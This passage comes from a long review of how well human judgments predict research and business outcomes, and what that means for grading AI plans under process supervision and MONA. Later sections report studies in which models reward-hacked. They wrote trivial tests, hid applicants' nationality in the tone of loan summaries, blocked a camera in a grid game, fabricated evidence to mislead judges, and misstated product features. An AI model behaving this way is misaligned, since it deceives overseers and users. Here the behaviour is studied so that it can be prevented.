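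The reviewers of the proposals also overlooked practical faults that became obvious in the finished papers. They rarely discussed the design of the experiments, whereas reviewers of the finished papers criticised missing comparisons with well-known methods, unusual measures of success, heavy computing requirements and results that might not apply elsewhere. Reviewers could have found some faults by checking the proposals. One of the model's ideas relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and another on two datasets that lacked the information the experiment needed.

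None of this fully explains why the model's ideas lost so much more of their scores while human ideas mostly kept theirs, since reviewers presumably gave both the benefit of the doubt. Human researchers may propose methods they have some practical reason to believe in, while a model can write an equally convincing proposal without one. The agent's tournament may have added to the problem. If its ranking favoured the same features that impress reviewers, choosing from thousands of candidates would have selected for those features more than for methods that work, much as training an AI system against graders might. Si and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

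### Choosing the better of two ideas

Asking experts which of two methods will perform better is much less vague than asking them how exciting an idea is, and the answer doesn't depend on another reviewer's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published papers that had compared them on several benchmarks (standard tests). They counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one.

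Twenty-five NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, predicted which of two methods would perform better. Each group of five judged 6 to 12 pairs of methods, and about two-thirds of the researchers had published on their assigned topic. After reading descriptions of the two methods that left out the results, they spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction. The majority of the five was right about 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), roughly the same as guessing.

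With 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' accuracy is roughly

0.489 ± 1.96 × √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45)

which runs from about 34% to 63%. The experts may therefore have been no better than chance, or they may have had a modest ability that this test was too small to detect. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 380 pairs.

The researchers didn't agree much either. Wen and colleagues report that individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to form the majority. A majority vote improves accuracy only if the individual voters tend to be right, and there is little sign that these researchers did.

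Wen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of the best researcher in each topic, which came to 60%. They call this a ceiling for human performance because they picked the best researchers after seeing their results. This figure is weak evidence that any of them had real skill, because if five people independently guess on nine pairs, the best of them will be right nearly 70% of the time on average.

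The team then built a system to make the same predictions by training the language model GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and adding a program that finds and summarises related papers. Each test pair included at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The system predicted 29 of the experts' 45 pairs correctly (64.4%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 78%). If the experts and the system were equally good and made their mistakes independently, a gap at least as large as the observed seven pairs would still occur about one time in five. The study is therefore better evidence that experts find the task hard than that the system beats them.

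Across the full test set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time, so it clearly had some predictive ability. Wen and colleagues describe the experts' 45 pairs as challenging, and the experts might have done better on more typical pairs. The scoring was also stricter for the system, which saw every pair twice in opposite orders and had to choose the same method both times to get credit. Random answers would be right only 25% of the time under that rule. Wen and colleagues conclude that the untrained models that scored about 50% were guessing, but given that 25% baseline, they may not have been.

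Experts often picked the worse method when it involved more advanced mathematics than the better one. The system was less sensitive to this, but superficial features still affected it. Wen and colleagues used a language model to propose 289 features that might sway the system, such as how specialised a method was. On average, the system picked the better method in 81% of pairs when a feature favoured that method and in 69% when it favoured the worse one.

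The outcomes in this study are measurements that the papers' authors chose to publish. Authors have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a correct prediction may partly reflect which method a paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues also ran a smaller test that didn't rely on published results, using 33 comparisons from the Stanford projects. The system was right about 21 of them (64%). That could be chance, and it doesn't show how much better the system did than always betting against the new idea.

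### Training a model on past results

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, extended this approach with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark results. They trained a small language model on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others. It judged 77.1% of these correctly, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5, under the same strict rule, by which random answers score 25%. They compared their models only with other models, so the study doesn't show how experts would have done.

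The advantage from training depended heavily on the field. The training leaderboards covered NLP, and the small model's 16-point lead over GPT-5 disappeared on 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry. Both models were right on only 46% of these pairs, and the best of the other trained versions reached 49%. Both models' scores fell partly because the newer pairs included closer contests. The small model may have learned more about which kinds of NLP methods tend to win than about how to judge a method.

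Mule and colleagues also trained versions to explain each choice, and found that accuracy didn't depend on a good explanation. One version, rewarded mainly for correct predictions, stopped giving explanations during training. When the team penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before each choice, but still chose correctly in about 73% of the NLP pairs. Another version's explanations often said that one method was more recent, even when neither description contained a date.

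### Running a small test first

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used predictions to decide which experiments an AI agent should run. The agent writes code to train machine-learning models, and it can propose changes much faster than it can test them. Language models were unreliable at forecasting the exact result of a change, so the team asked them only which of several candidate changes looked most promising. The team used existing models without further training.

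On 1,000 pairs from earlier runs, three leading models chose the better candidate 65–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were given the code and the results of previous experiments, which is more information than the short descriptions Wen's experts read. Letting the model run simplified versions of the candidates for five minutes raised accuracy to 79%. Four hours of such tests raised it only to 84%, so five minutes was enough for most of the gain.

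These choices also improved the agent's final results. Over 24-hour runs on 20 tasks, its average score was 0.684 when it picked candidates at random, 0.711 when a model chose by reading them, and 0.729 when the model could run short tests. Testing every candidate in full and keeping the best gave 0.748, so the short tests achieved about 70% of the possible gain over random choice. The improvement over random choice was barely statistically significant. This comparison also didn't include human researchers.

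### Whether an explanation improves the forecast

A research proposal usually explains why its method should work, and reviewers read the explanation before they score the idea. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help a language model predict results. An AI agent explained why a planned change to an experiment should matter. The language model then predicted the effect of the change, sometimes with the explanation and sometimes with only a description of the experiment.

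In 72 experiments on predicting how molecules behave in laboratory tests, reading the explanation barely changed the forecaster's average error, which was 0.0206 without it and 0.0204 with it. But when the forecaster predicted the same experiment twice, the gap between its answers was about 64% smaller if it had read the explanation. If human reviewers react in the same way, a well-argued proposal could bring their scores closer together without making them more accurate.

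In a separate check, Ning and colleagues gave the forecaster an explanation that researchers had written about a mechanism they already knew was at work, and its average error fell by 2.6 percentage points. The forecaster could therefore use a good explanation, but the agent's explanations had apparently added little to what it could infer from the description.

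## Why judgment predicts outcomes better in some cases than in others

Forecasts of replications correlated with the results at 0.58, while grant scores, business-plan scores and ratings of AI research ideas had little or no relation to what happened later. The table below compares one main study from each of the six fields. No published study has tested ratings of intelligence reports against accuracy. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, measured only how much raters agreed with each other, so the table gives reliability for that field instead.

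| Items judged | Outcome measure | Delay | Judges averaged | Did the study follow low-rated items? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded NIH grant proposals (Fang and colleagues) | Citations to the resulting papers | 5 to 33 years | 3 reviewers, then a committee | No | AUC 0.54 |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 | Citations | 7 years | About 3 | Partly (680 of 1,264 rejected papers) | r = 0.05 for accepted papers, 0.22 for rejected ones |
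| Published findings (Gordon and colleagues) | Significant effect in the same direction in a new study | Months to a few years | Dozens of traders | Yes | r = 0.58 |
| Reasoning in intelligence reports (Marcoci and colleagues) | None | None | 1 to 15 | Not applicable | Reliability of 0.37 for one rater, 0.90 for 15 |
| Nigerian business plans that won no grant | Survival of the business | 3 years | Probably 1 | Yes, after a first cut | Survival 0.2 percentage points lower per standard deviation of score |
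| Pairs of AI methods (Wen and colleagues) | Which method won on more benchmarks | None (the results already existed) | 5 | Yes, but only methods in published comparisons | 48.9% of pairs correct |

### Putting the results on one scale

Most of these results can be converted to a correlation, given some assumptions. For an AUC, suppose that the scores of successes and failures follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The AUC then determines d, the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. (It is √2 times the point on a standard normal curve that has a share of the curve equal to the AUC below it.) If a share p of the items succeed, the correlation is

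r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

The two forecasting methods in SCORE, the large replication programme, had a median AUC of 0.76, which is equivalent to a d of almost 1. If half the claims replicate (p = 0.5), 1/(p(1 − p)) is 4 and r is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Half is a reasonable assumption because the Center for Open Science reports that 49% of the 164 papers in SCORE's replication study replicated. The 37 replications used to check the forecasts may have had a different success rate, but even a rate of 70% would lower r only to 0.42.

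Rare outcomes make a bigger difference, because they lower the r that a given AUC converts to. The US intelligence community's prediction market had an AUC of 0.82, clearly better than SCORE's 0.76, but both convert to an r of about 0.45 because only 18% of the events in the prediction market happened.

For choices between two items, the formula for pairs works in reverse:

r = sin(π × (share correct − 0.5))

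The AI experts' 48.9% therefore converts to an r of −0.03. Its confidence interval of 34% to 63% becomes roughly −0.5 to 0.4, so this result is much less certain than the others. The conversion also assumes randomly chosen pairs, but Wen and colleagues gave the experts a difficult subset and took both methods in each pair from the same paper so that differences in experimental setup wouldn't affect the comparison.

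| Result | Approximate r | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| NIH grants, AUC 0.54 | 0.09 | Scores and citations are jointly normal |
| NeurIPS papers | 0.05 and 0.22 | None (reported as r, using logarithms of citations) |
| Replication markets, pooled | 0.58 | None (reported as r) |
| SCORE forecasts, AUC 0.76 | 0.45 | Half the claims replicate |
| Forecasts inferred from US intelligence reports, AUC 0.67 | 0.23 | 18% of events happen |
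| Nigerian business plans | 0.00 | The chance of survival changes steadily with the score |
| AI method pairs, 48.9% | −0.03 | Random pairs |

The grant figure can be checked against the r² of 0.0078 that Fang and colleagues also report, which has a square root of 0.09. The reliability of intelligence ratings cannot be converted into a predictive validity because it sets only the maximum, which is √0.37, or 0.61, for a single rater.

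The scale still somewhat understates the accuracy of replication forecasts, because a normally distributed score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome. When half the items succeed, the highest possible correlation is about 0.80. Citations vary by degree and don't have this limit. If replication also varied by degree, with success defined as the top half, SCORE's correlation of 0.45 would correspond to about 0.56, and the pooled 0.58 to about 0.73. The gap between replication forecasts and grant scores is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

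### Delay

A longer delay gives luck and outside events more time to affect an outcome. The replication forecasts fit this explanation, since their results came within months or a few years, while work funded by some of the NIH grants had been cited for three decades.

The AI research ideas do not fit this pattern. Si and colleagues gave researchers only three months to test them, which left little time for anything else to affect the results, but the scores before and after testing were still almost unrelated. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few extreme projects, were just as weak for the overall score, at 0.12 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better, although they were predicting the results of experiments that other researchers had already run.

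### A clear outcome measure

Replication forecasters know what outcome they are predicting, but a grant reviewer who gives a proposal a high score for "impact" may not have citations in mind. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* shows that the accuracy of forecasts can depend on how success is defined. Across 26 findings, survey forecasts correlated at 0.48 with whether the replication was statistically significant, which was what the forecasters were trying to predict. They had almost no relation to the result of a test of whether the new effect differed in size from the original. Someone who used only the second measure might have concluded that the forecasters had no skill.

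The choice of measure can matter a lot in other fields too. The Center for Open Science says that SCORE's measures of credibility, such as whether a finding replicates and whether a different analysis of the same data supports it, were only weakly related to one another.

But a clear outcome isn't enough to make judgments accurate. The Nigerian judges knew they were supposed to pick the firms most likely to succeed, and firm survival is about as clear as business outcomes get. Wen and colleagues took even more care, removing ties and any pair tested on fewer than three benchmarks, then having students check the data against the original papers. Over four rounds, the share of labels the students found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%. Errors that rare can't explain why the experts did no better than chance.

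### Evidence already in the item

People predicting whether a published finding will replicate already have results from an earlier test of the same hypothesis. In Gordon and colleagues' data, the original p-value alone had a correlation of 0.46 with replication outcomes, compared with 0.58 for prediction markets.

In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 participants forecast the results of 22 new hypothesis tests from a US defence research programme. The forecasters had no original p-values to go on, and the study found little evidence that they could predict the results. Forecasts as good as the pooled replication forecasts would have shown a significant correlation in a sample of 22 about four times in five, so these forecasts were probably worse. A sample that small would usually miss a weaker correlation of 0.3. The tests also used a different kind of statistics, which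 may have confused the forecasters. According to the paper, experts have successfully predicted new results in other surveys.

The results for COVID-19 claims are consistent with this. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a separate team's survey forecasts correlated at 0.49 with the outcomes, compared with 0.47 for market prices set from the p-values alone.

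This explanation also fits the results for business plans. The Nigerian judges never saw some of the facts that best predicted success, while the Ghanaian judges, whose predictions were better, could question the owners of established businesses.

NeurIPS reviewers had complete papers, with all the experiments and results, but still predicted citations poorly. This seems to contradict the explanation that judgments predict outcomes better when the evidence is more informative. The explanation could still hold if "informative" means informative about the outcome being predicted. A paper's results may help reviewers judge whether its method works but not help much in predicting how many people will later cite it. This refinement is sensible, but it makes the explanation harder to disprove, since anyone can explain away a failed prediction by saying the evidence was about something else.

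### Averaging the judges

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises the US intelligence community for concentrating on analysts' biases while virtually ignoring random error, which averaging reduces. The replication markets, which pooled the opinions of dozens of people, are consistent with the idea that averaging improves prediction.

Combining many judgments doesn't always predict outcomes well. In the clearest example, the combined interest of about 144 MIT mentors had a correlation of only about 0.13 with a venture's later success. Taking a vote of five AI experts didn't improve their predictions either, and NIH scores already average the votes of a whole committee.

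Averaging can explain only part of the difference, because even an infinite number of judges would raise one judge's correlation by a factor of only 1/√(reliability). With a reliability of 0.3, that factor is 1.8, so averaging could raise a correlation of 0.09 to 0.16 at most. Averaging can greatly improve predictions from judges who already have some skill, but it can't bring the correlation for grant scores anywhere near that for replication forecasts.

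### Range restriction

Range restriction clearly affects the NIH results, since Lindner and Nakamura found that institutes funded only 17.4% of applications. It is much less of a problem for the replication forecasts.

Correcting for the restriction raises the grant correlation from 0.09 to about 0.19, still far below 0.58. To reduce a correlation of 0.58 to 0.09, selection would have to shrink the standard deviation of the scores to about an eighth of what it was. If the scores were normally distributed, even funding only one application in 10,000 wouldn't shrink it that much.

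Range restriction also can't explain the weak results for Si and colleagues' AI ideas and the Nigerian business plans, where it was absent or mild. The findings tested in replication studies were range-restricted, since journals had accepted all of them, yet forecasters could still tell many of those that held up from those that didn't.

### Why six cases cannot settle it

The replication forecasts had a fairly short delay, a clear outcome, informative p-values, many forecasters and no selection on the forecasts themselves. NIH grants had almost none of these advantages. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference matters, and the other four cases don't help enough. A linear model with five explanations and a constant has six adjustable numbers, so it could usually fit six results perfectly even if all five explanations were wrong, and only five of the six cases have a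 result to fit.

Factors outside the five explanations may also matter. Among the four replication projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, the rank correlation between market prices and outcomes ranged from 0.30 in experimental economics to 0.84 for studies from *Nature* and *Science*, even though all four projects used similar markets and forecasters. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although the projects had only 18 to 40 findings each. The *Nature* and *Science* replications had larger samples relative to the effects they tested, which made their outcomes less noisy. Some fields may also be easier to forecast.

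Of the five explanations, the best supported is that some items already contain evidence about the outcome, because forecasters did nearly the same task with that evidence (the p-value result) and without it (the 22 new hypothesis tests). But this comparison wasn't controlled. A controlled one would randomly split forecasters into two groups, give both the same findings, and hide the p-values and sample sizes from one group.

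### What a given correlation is worth

A correlation that looks too weak to be useful can still help someone who has many items to choose from. Suppose scores and outcomes are jointly normal. An item whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected outcome r × z standard deviations above average. If someone picks the best-rated of n items, the expected gain over picking one at random is

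gain = r × (expected maximum of n normal draws)

in standard deviations of the outcome. The expected maximum is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

| r | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

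An outcome 0.31 standard deviations above average is at about the 62nd percentile, and one 0.92 above is at the 82nd. If ratings correlate with outcomes at 0.2, the best-rated of ten items will still turn out worse than average nearly 40% of the time.

The value of a gain of 0.15 or 0.31 depends on how much the outcomes vary. Among NIH grants with similar scores, the standard deviation is about 600 citations. Even at an r of 0.09, choosing the best-scored of ten fundable proposals would gain roughly 80 citations on average, more than a quarter of the mean for a grant. The choice would still often look like a mistake, because citations vary between grants by much more than 80.

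The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. In the earlier worked example, a single rater had a reliability of 0.3 and an observed r of 0.27. With fifty ratings, having five raters judge each of ten items raises r to 0.41 and gains 0.64 standard deviations. Having one rater judge each of fifty items leaves r at 0.27 but offers more items to choose from, and gains 0.62. If extra items take little work to produce, adding items therefore helps about as much as adding raters. If each item takes a researcher a week, adding raters is a much better choice.

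All this assumes that the relation is equally steep throughout, and a choice among shortlisted proposals needs the lower, range-restricted r.

### Discarding poor items

A score that predicts outcomes weakly is better for removing the worst items than for finding the best one. If scores correlate with outcomes at r = 0.2, the lowest-scoring tenth of items contains only about 5% of those that turn out to be in the best tenth. Dropping the lowest-scoring tenth saves a tenth of the cost of carrying out every item and keeps about 95% of the most successful ones. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would save much more, but would lose about 83% of the most successful items.

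Discarding a small group of the lowest-scored items is safer because it relies on the score only where it is most extreme, and because most items would not have been outstanding anyway. This is true even in the normal model, where scores are equally informative at both ends. A larger cut loses more of the best items. Dropping the lower-scored half at r = 0.2 would lose about 36% of the best tenth, which could badly hurt a venture capital firm that gets most of its return from a few companies.

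In practice, some scores seem to predict outcomes better at the low end of the scale. The replication markets and surveys were both more reliable when they predicted failure. Of the 22 findings that survey respondents expected to fail, only two replicated. Quality scores at NeurIPS were also more strongly related to citations among rejected papers than among accepted ones. The NIH data don't show this pattern among funded grants. Clancy suggests that peer review may be better at keeping really bad ideas from being funded, which is plausible, but data on funded grants can't test it.

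### Plans, finished work and reasoning

People who judge plans, such as grant proposals, business plans and untested AI ideas, must guess how well someone will carry them out and what will change along the way, as well as whether the idea is good. Most correlations between judgments of plans and later outcomes are between about −0.1 and 0.2. There is much more evidence for grants, with over 100,000 in the NIH data, than for AI ideas, where the two main studies covered 43 projects and 45 pairs.

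Finished work often contains results that the judge can see. Those results help a lot in predicting another test of the same claim, but much less in predicting popularity. Correlations between judgments and outcomes range from 0.05 for accepted NeurIPS papers to 0.58 for replication forecasts, so whether work is finished is, by itself, a poor guide to how well people can judge it.

Ratings of reasoning have the least evidence behind them, because no published study has compared them with later outcomes. They also may not measure a single quality. Marcoci and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items on a scale vary together, for the eight criteria their raters used. It averaged 0.61, which they describe as questionable. A report could therefore get a high total for its sourcing, its logic or its treatment of uncertainty, and these may not be equally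 good signs that its forecast is right.

We can't infer from the results for plans and finished work how well grades of reasoning predict outcomes. A replication forecaster predicts what will happen, and a grant reviewer's score includes such a prediction. But someone who grades reasoning can give full marks to an argument and still expect its conclusion to be wrong, for example because they know something the writer didn't.

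## What the evidence implies for people who grade AI reasoning

Suppose a laboratory wants an AI system to plan five-year research programmes on new kinds of batteries. The system has to choose the first experiments, divide the budget and decide what to do if early results disappoint. To train it, the laboratory needs a score for each plan.

One option is to carry out the plans, test the batteries five years later and reward the system for the plans that worked. This is *outcome supervision*, or training on the measured results of what a system did. The alternative is *process supervision*, or training on people's judgments of a system's steps or plans. A *grader* is a person who scores an AI system's plan, reasoning or output. In process supervision, a grader reads each plan now, and training rewards the steps the grader thinks are sound.

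Outcome supervision is very slow for a task like this. Suppose plans that start with prototype cells succeed 60% of the time and plans that start with computer simulations succeed 40% of the time. A study would need about 97 completed programmes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Graders could read that many plans in a few weeks. But their grades are useful only if the plans that would have worked get higher grades, and reviewers of human plans have mostly been poor at telling which plans would work.

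### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision in a 2022 post for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They point out that for some of the most important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy and AI safety research, results come too late to train on. If training depends on results, AI will improve faster at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. They also worry that a system trained on a measured result will eventually learn to raise the measurement by any means, including tampering with sensors.

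They propose dividing a long task into short steps that a person can understand and judge separately. In a literature review, for example, the steps include checking whether each study addresses the question, whether it was a randomised trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. For a system that advises a business, outcome supervision would reward decisions that look good in hindsight, whereas process supervision would train the system to imitate decisions that "look good to a human supervisor in foresight". The supervisor would have AI tools to help examine those decisions.

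Stuhlmüller and Byun note that people often trust a process before they see its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. But engineers learn which practices to trust largely from earlier successes and failures. Reviewers likewise prefer randomised trials because weaker designs have so often misled them. Graders of research programmes know much less about which plans to trust, because few people have checked which kinds succeed.

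By the post's own account, training on final results can almost always do better on any one metric. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained that way replaced more structured ones.

### How MONA replaces long-run reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to get a high numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

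reward now + expected sum of later rewards

A good result in year five can therefore reinforce a choice from year one, even if nobody understands why the choice helped. MONA replaces the second term with a judgment from an overseer, who may be a person or another system:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. For the battery programme, training would work like this:

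1. The system proposes a step, such as spending the first year on prototype cells.
2. The overseer scores any immediate result and estimates how useful the step will be later, without waiting to see what it leads to.
3. Training makes the system more likely to propose steps with a high total. Rewards from later steps don't count towards this one.
4. The programme moves on, and the overseer judges the next step in the same way.

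The system can still learn to plan years ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through a combination of steps that its designers would not want. The overseer doesn't have to detect the hack, because the system gets no reward at an early step for making a later hack possible.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three small test environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well with programs that failed a better set of tests. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

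In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loans using only its summaries. The team built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the wording of its summaries, for example, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the model's decisions.

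The third was a simple grid game in which the system was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could score twice by blocking a camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's released data that ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to it in none.

MONA can keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

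### Approval as a forecast

In MONA, the overseer must judge a step before its consequences are known. When Farquhar and colleagues relaxed this rule, reward hacking returned. They gave each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on whether the copy made the right decision. The system learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the copy responded to that tone.

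An overseer's approval is a forecast, and how well it predicts long-run success limits what the system can learn from it about that success. If overseers consistently prefer to start with simulations when prototypes work better, the system will learn to start with simulations, and it will never receive the results that would correct the mistake.

This limit may be looser than you would expect from the low correlation for individual grades, because a system trains on thousands of grades and their random errors partly cancel. In the worked example at the start, using unlimited raters raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.50, and a system trained on many people's grades could in principle get closer to 0.50. But errors that the graders share don't cancel, and the system will learn them more thoroughly from more grades.

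Farquhar and colleagues also added errors to the approval in the grid game. As the approval got worse, the system needed real rewards from more of the following steps to do the task well. But with rewards from too many steps, it learned to block the camera. So when overseers forecast poorly, it is harder to train a system to perform well without risking that it cheats.

Heath replaced the exact approval with estimates from simple statistical models. In the best run, the system never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath points out that a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run is weak evidence about imperfect approval, because it had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million.

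### Why correlations from human work may not carry over

Suppose a grader's score is the plan's real value plus an unrelated error, where value has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 3. The scores then have a variance of 4, and their correlation with value is 1/√4, or 0.5. A plan that scores one point higher is worth 1/4 of a point more on average.

Suppose that training the system on these grades doubles the spread of the errors, perhaps because some plans now contain what graders like to see and others don't. The error variance rises to 12 and the score variance to 13. The correlation falls to 1/√13, or 0.28, and one point of score is now worth only 1/13, or 0.08. Anyone using the old figure would overestimate the benefit of a higher score by a factor of more than three.

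| Change caused by training | Error variance | r | Value predicted by one point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The spread of errors doubles | 12 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Every plan gains 4 points from better presentation | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One plan in 1,000 gains 20 points from a trick | 3.4 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The error in the third row is easy to miss because making every plan equally more persuasive doesn't change the correlation. But it raises the average score by four points, which wrongly suggests that the plans are worth a full point more. Experts' overrating of model-written research ideas could be an error of this kind.

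The last row shows why a correlation measured before training can be falsely reassuring. A trick that appears in one plan in 1,000 hardly affects the correlation, so a study of a few hundred plans would probably miss it. A system trained to maximise the score may learn to use the trick in every plan, which would raise each plan's score by 20 points without adding any value.

Human applicants also write to please reviewers, so the correlations from grant panels already include some of this effect. But an applicant gets only a few reviews a year, whereas training can adjust an AI system against many thousands of scores. Good writing may also be a better sign of care and competence in a person than in a language model, which can write fluently about almost anything.

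### Approval without correctness

The usual way to train language models on human judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate outputs, a reward model is trained to predict those ratings, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

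Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students judged computer programs and had ten minutes for each. The passage task used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgments of similar answers. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
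|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After training, the model sometimes made up evidence and attributed it to the passage to defend a wrong answer. Its programs more often passed the few simple tests that judges tended to run, even when the programs failed harder ones.

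Later work has cast doubt on how much of this came from ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage, so training could only teach the language model to sound right. With full passages, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

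Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and not the human study. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern didn't return, so the cuts alone don't explain that pattern. They also report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design. The human results still show that persuasive wrong answers can fool people who have three minutes to check them, but they are poor evidence of how often normal training produces such answers. The corrected result fits the findings on replication forecasts, where judgments were more accurate when the material contained evidence about the outcome.

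Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found the same kind of gap. They trained a shopping assistant on ratings from a language model playing the customer. The customer's utility was −1 if the product lacked what they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. During training, ratings rose while average utility fell below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had a resolution they didn't have.

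A system can also win approval by not committing to an answer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and stopped giving definite answers. The paper shows mathematically that if a reward counts only surface features and doesn't penalise abstention, the best strategy is never to commit. A separate score meant to detect the problem also improved. The test set had only 84 items, but analysts who make vague forecasts benefit from the same weakness in a grading scheme.

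### Advantages that AI graders have

Grant reviewers usually see a finished document and can't test anything in it. A grader can ask an AI system why it chose a step, request an alternative, inspect its intermediate work or have it run a small pilot. Pilots look especially useful, since five-minute tests made language models much better at choosing between candidate experiments. Asking questions may also help, as it may have helped the business judges in Ghana.

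However, the system's answers to questions also come from its training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting a system explain an action before the overseer approves it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. In this kind of hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent, one action earns approval it doesn't deserve.

A laboratory can also average many graders' scores, which greatly improves agreement about reasoning. But *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no statistics on how well their graders agreed. Individual preferences may also be less settled than they appear. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

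Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could consult a research team or a prediction market, but more accurate forecasts are not always safer. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, which would lead the overseer to approve the trick. Graders need to predict whether a plan will produce the result people want, which may differ from the result the reward measures.

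Another option is to show graders simulated results, which worked well for the shopping assistant. Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what happened after each purchase before the customer gave a rating. Both ratings and utility then rose during training, and a study with real people also found improvements. Farquhar and colleagues are wary of simulated results because a system may learn to exploit the simulation over several steps. The disagreement matters less for simple purchases, where the simulator only has to check the product's features. For a five-year battery programme, the simulator would have to make a difficult forecast, and someone would have to measure its validity too.

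A fair comparison of graders with real results must also account for the noise in those results. Suppose a plan's quality explains a tenth of the variation in how programmes turn out. The results of two runs of the same plan would then correlate at only 0.1. If a grader's scores also correlate with results at 0.1, and the grader's errors are unrelated to luck, the scores are as good a guide to quality as one complete run of the programme, because both correlate with quality at √0.1, or about 0.32. Some of the weak correlations for human plans are therefore less discouraging than they look. Real results still have an advantage, because luck averages out over many programmes while graders' shared errors remain.

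### Whether the system's explanations help

Process supervision relies on the assumption that a system's reasoning helps predict whether its plan will work. The 72 experiments on molecules, in which an agent's explanations barely improved a language model's forecasts, were part of a study of 336 experiments by Ning and colleagues. The others were 120 small simulated learning problems and 144 changes to models that make predictions from tables of data. In all three settings, the forecaster sometimes got an explanation written for a different experiment. The team recorded all the forecasts before revealing the results.

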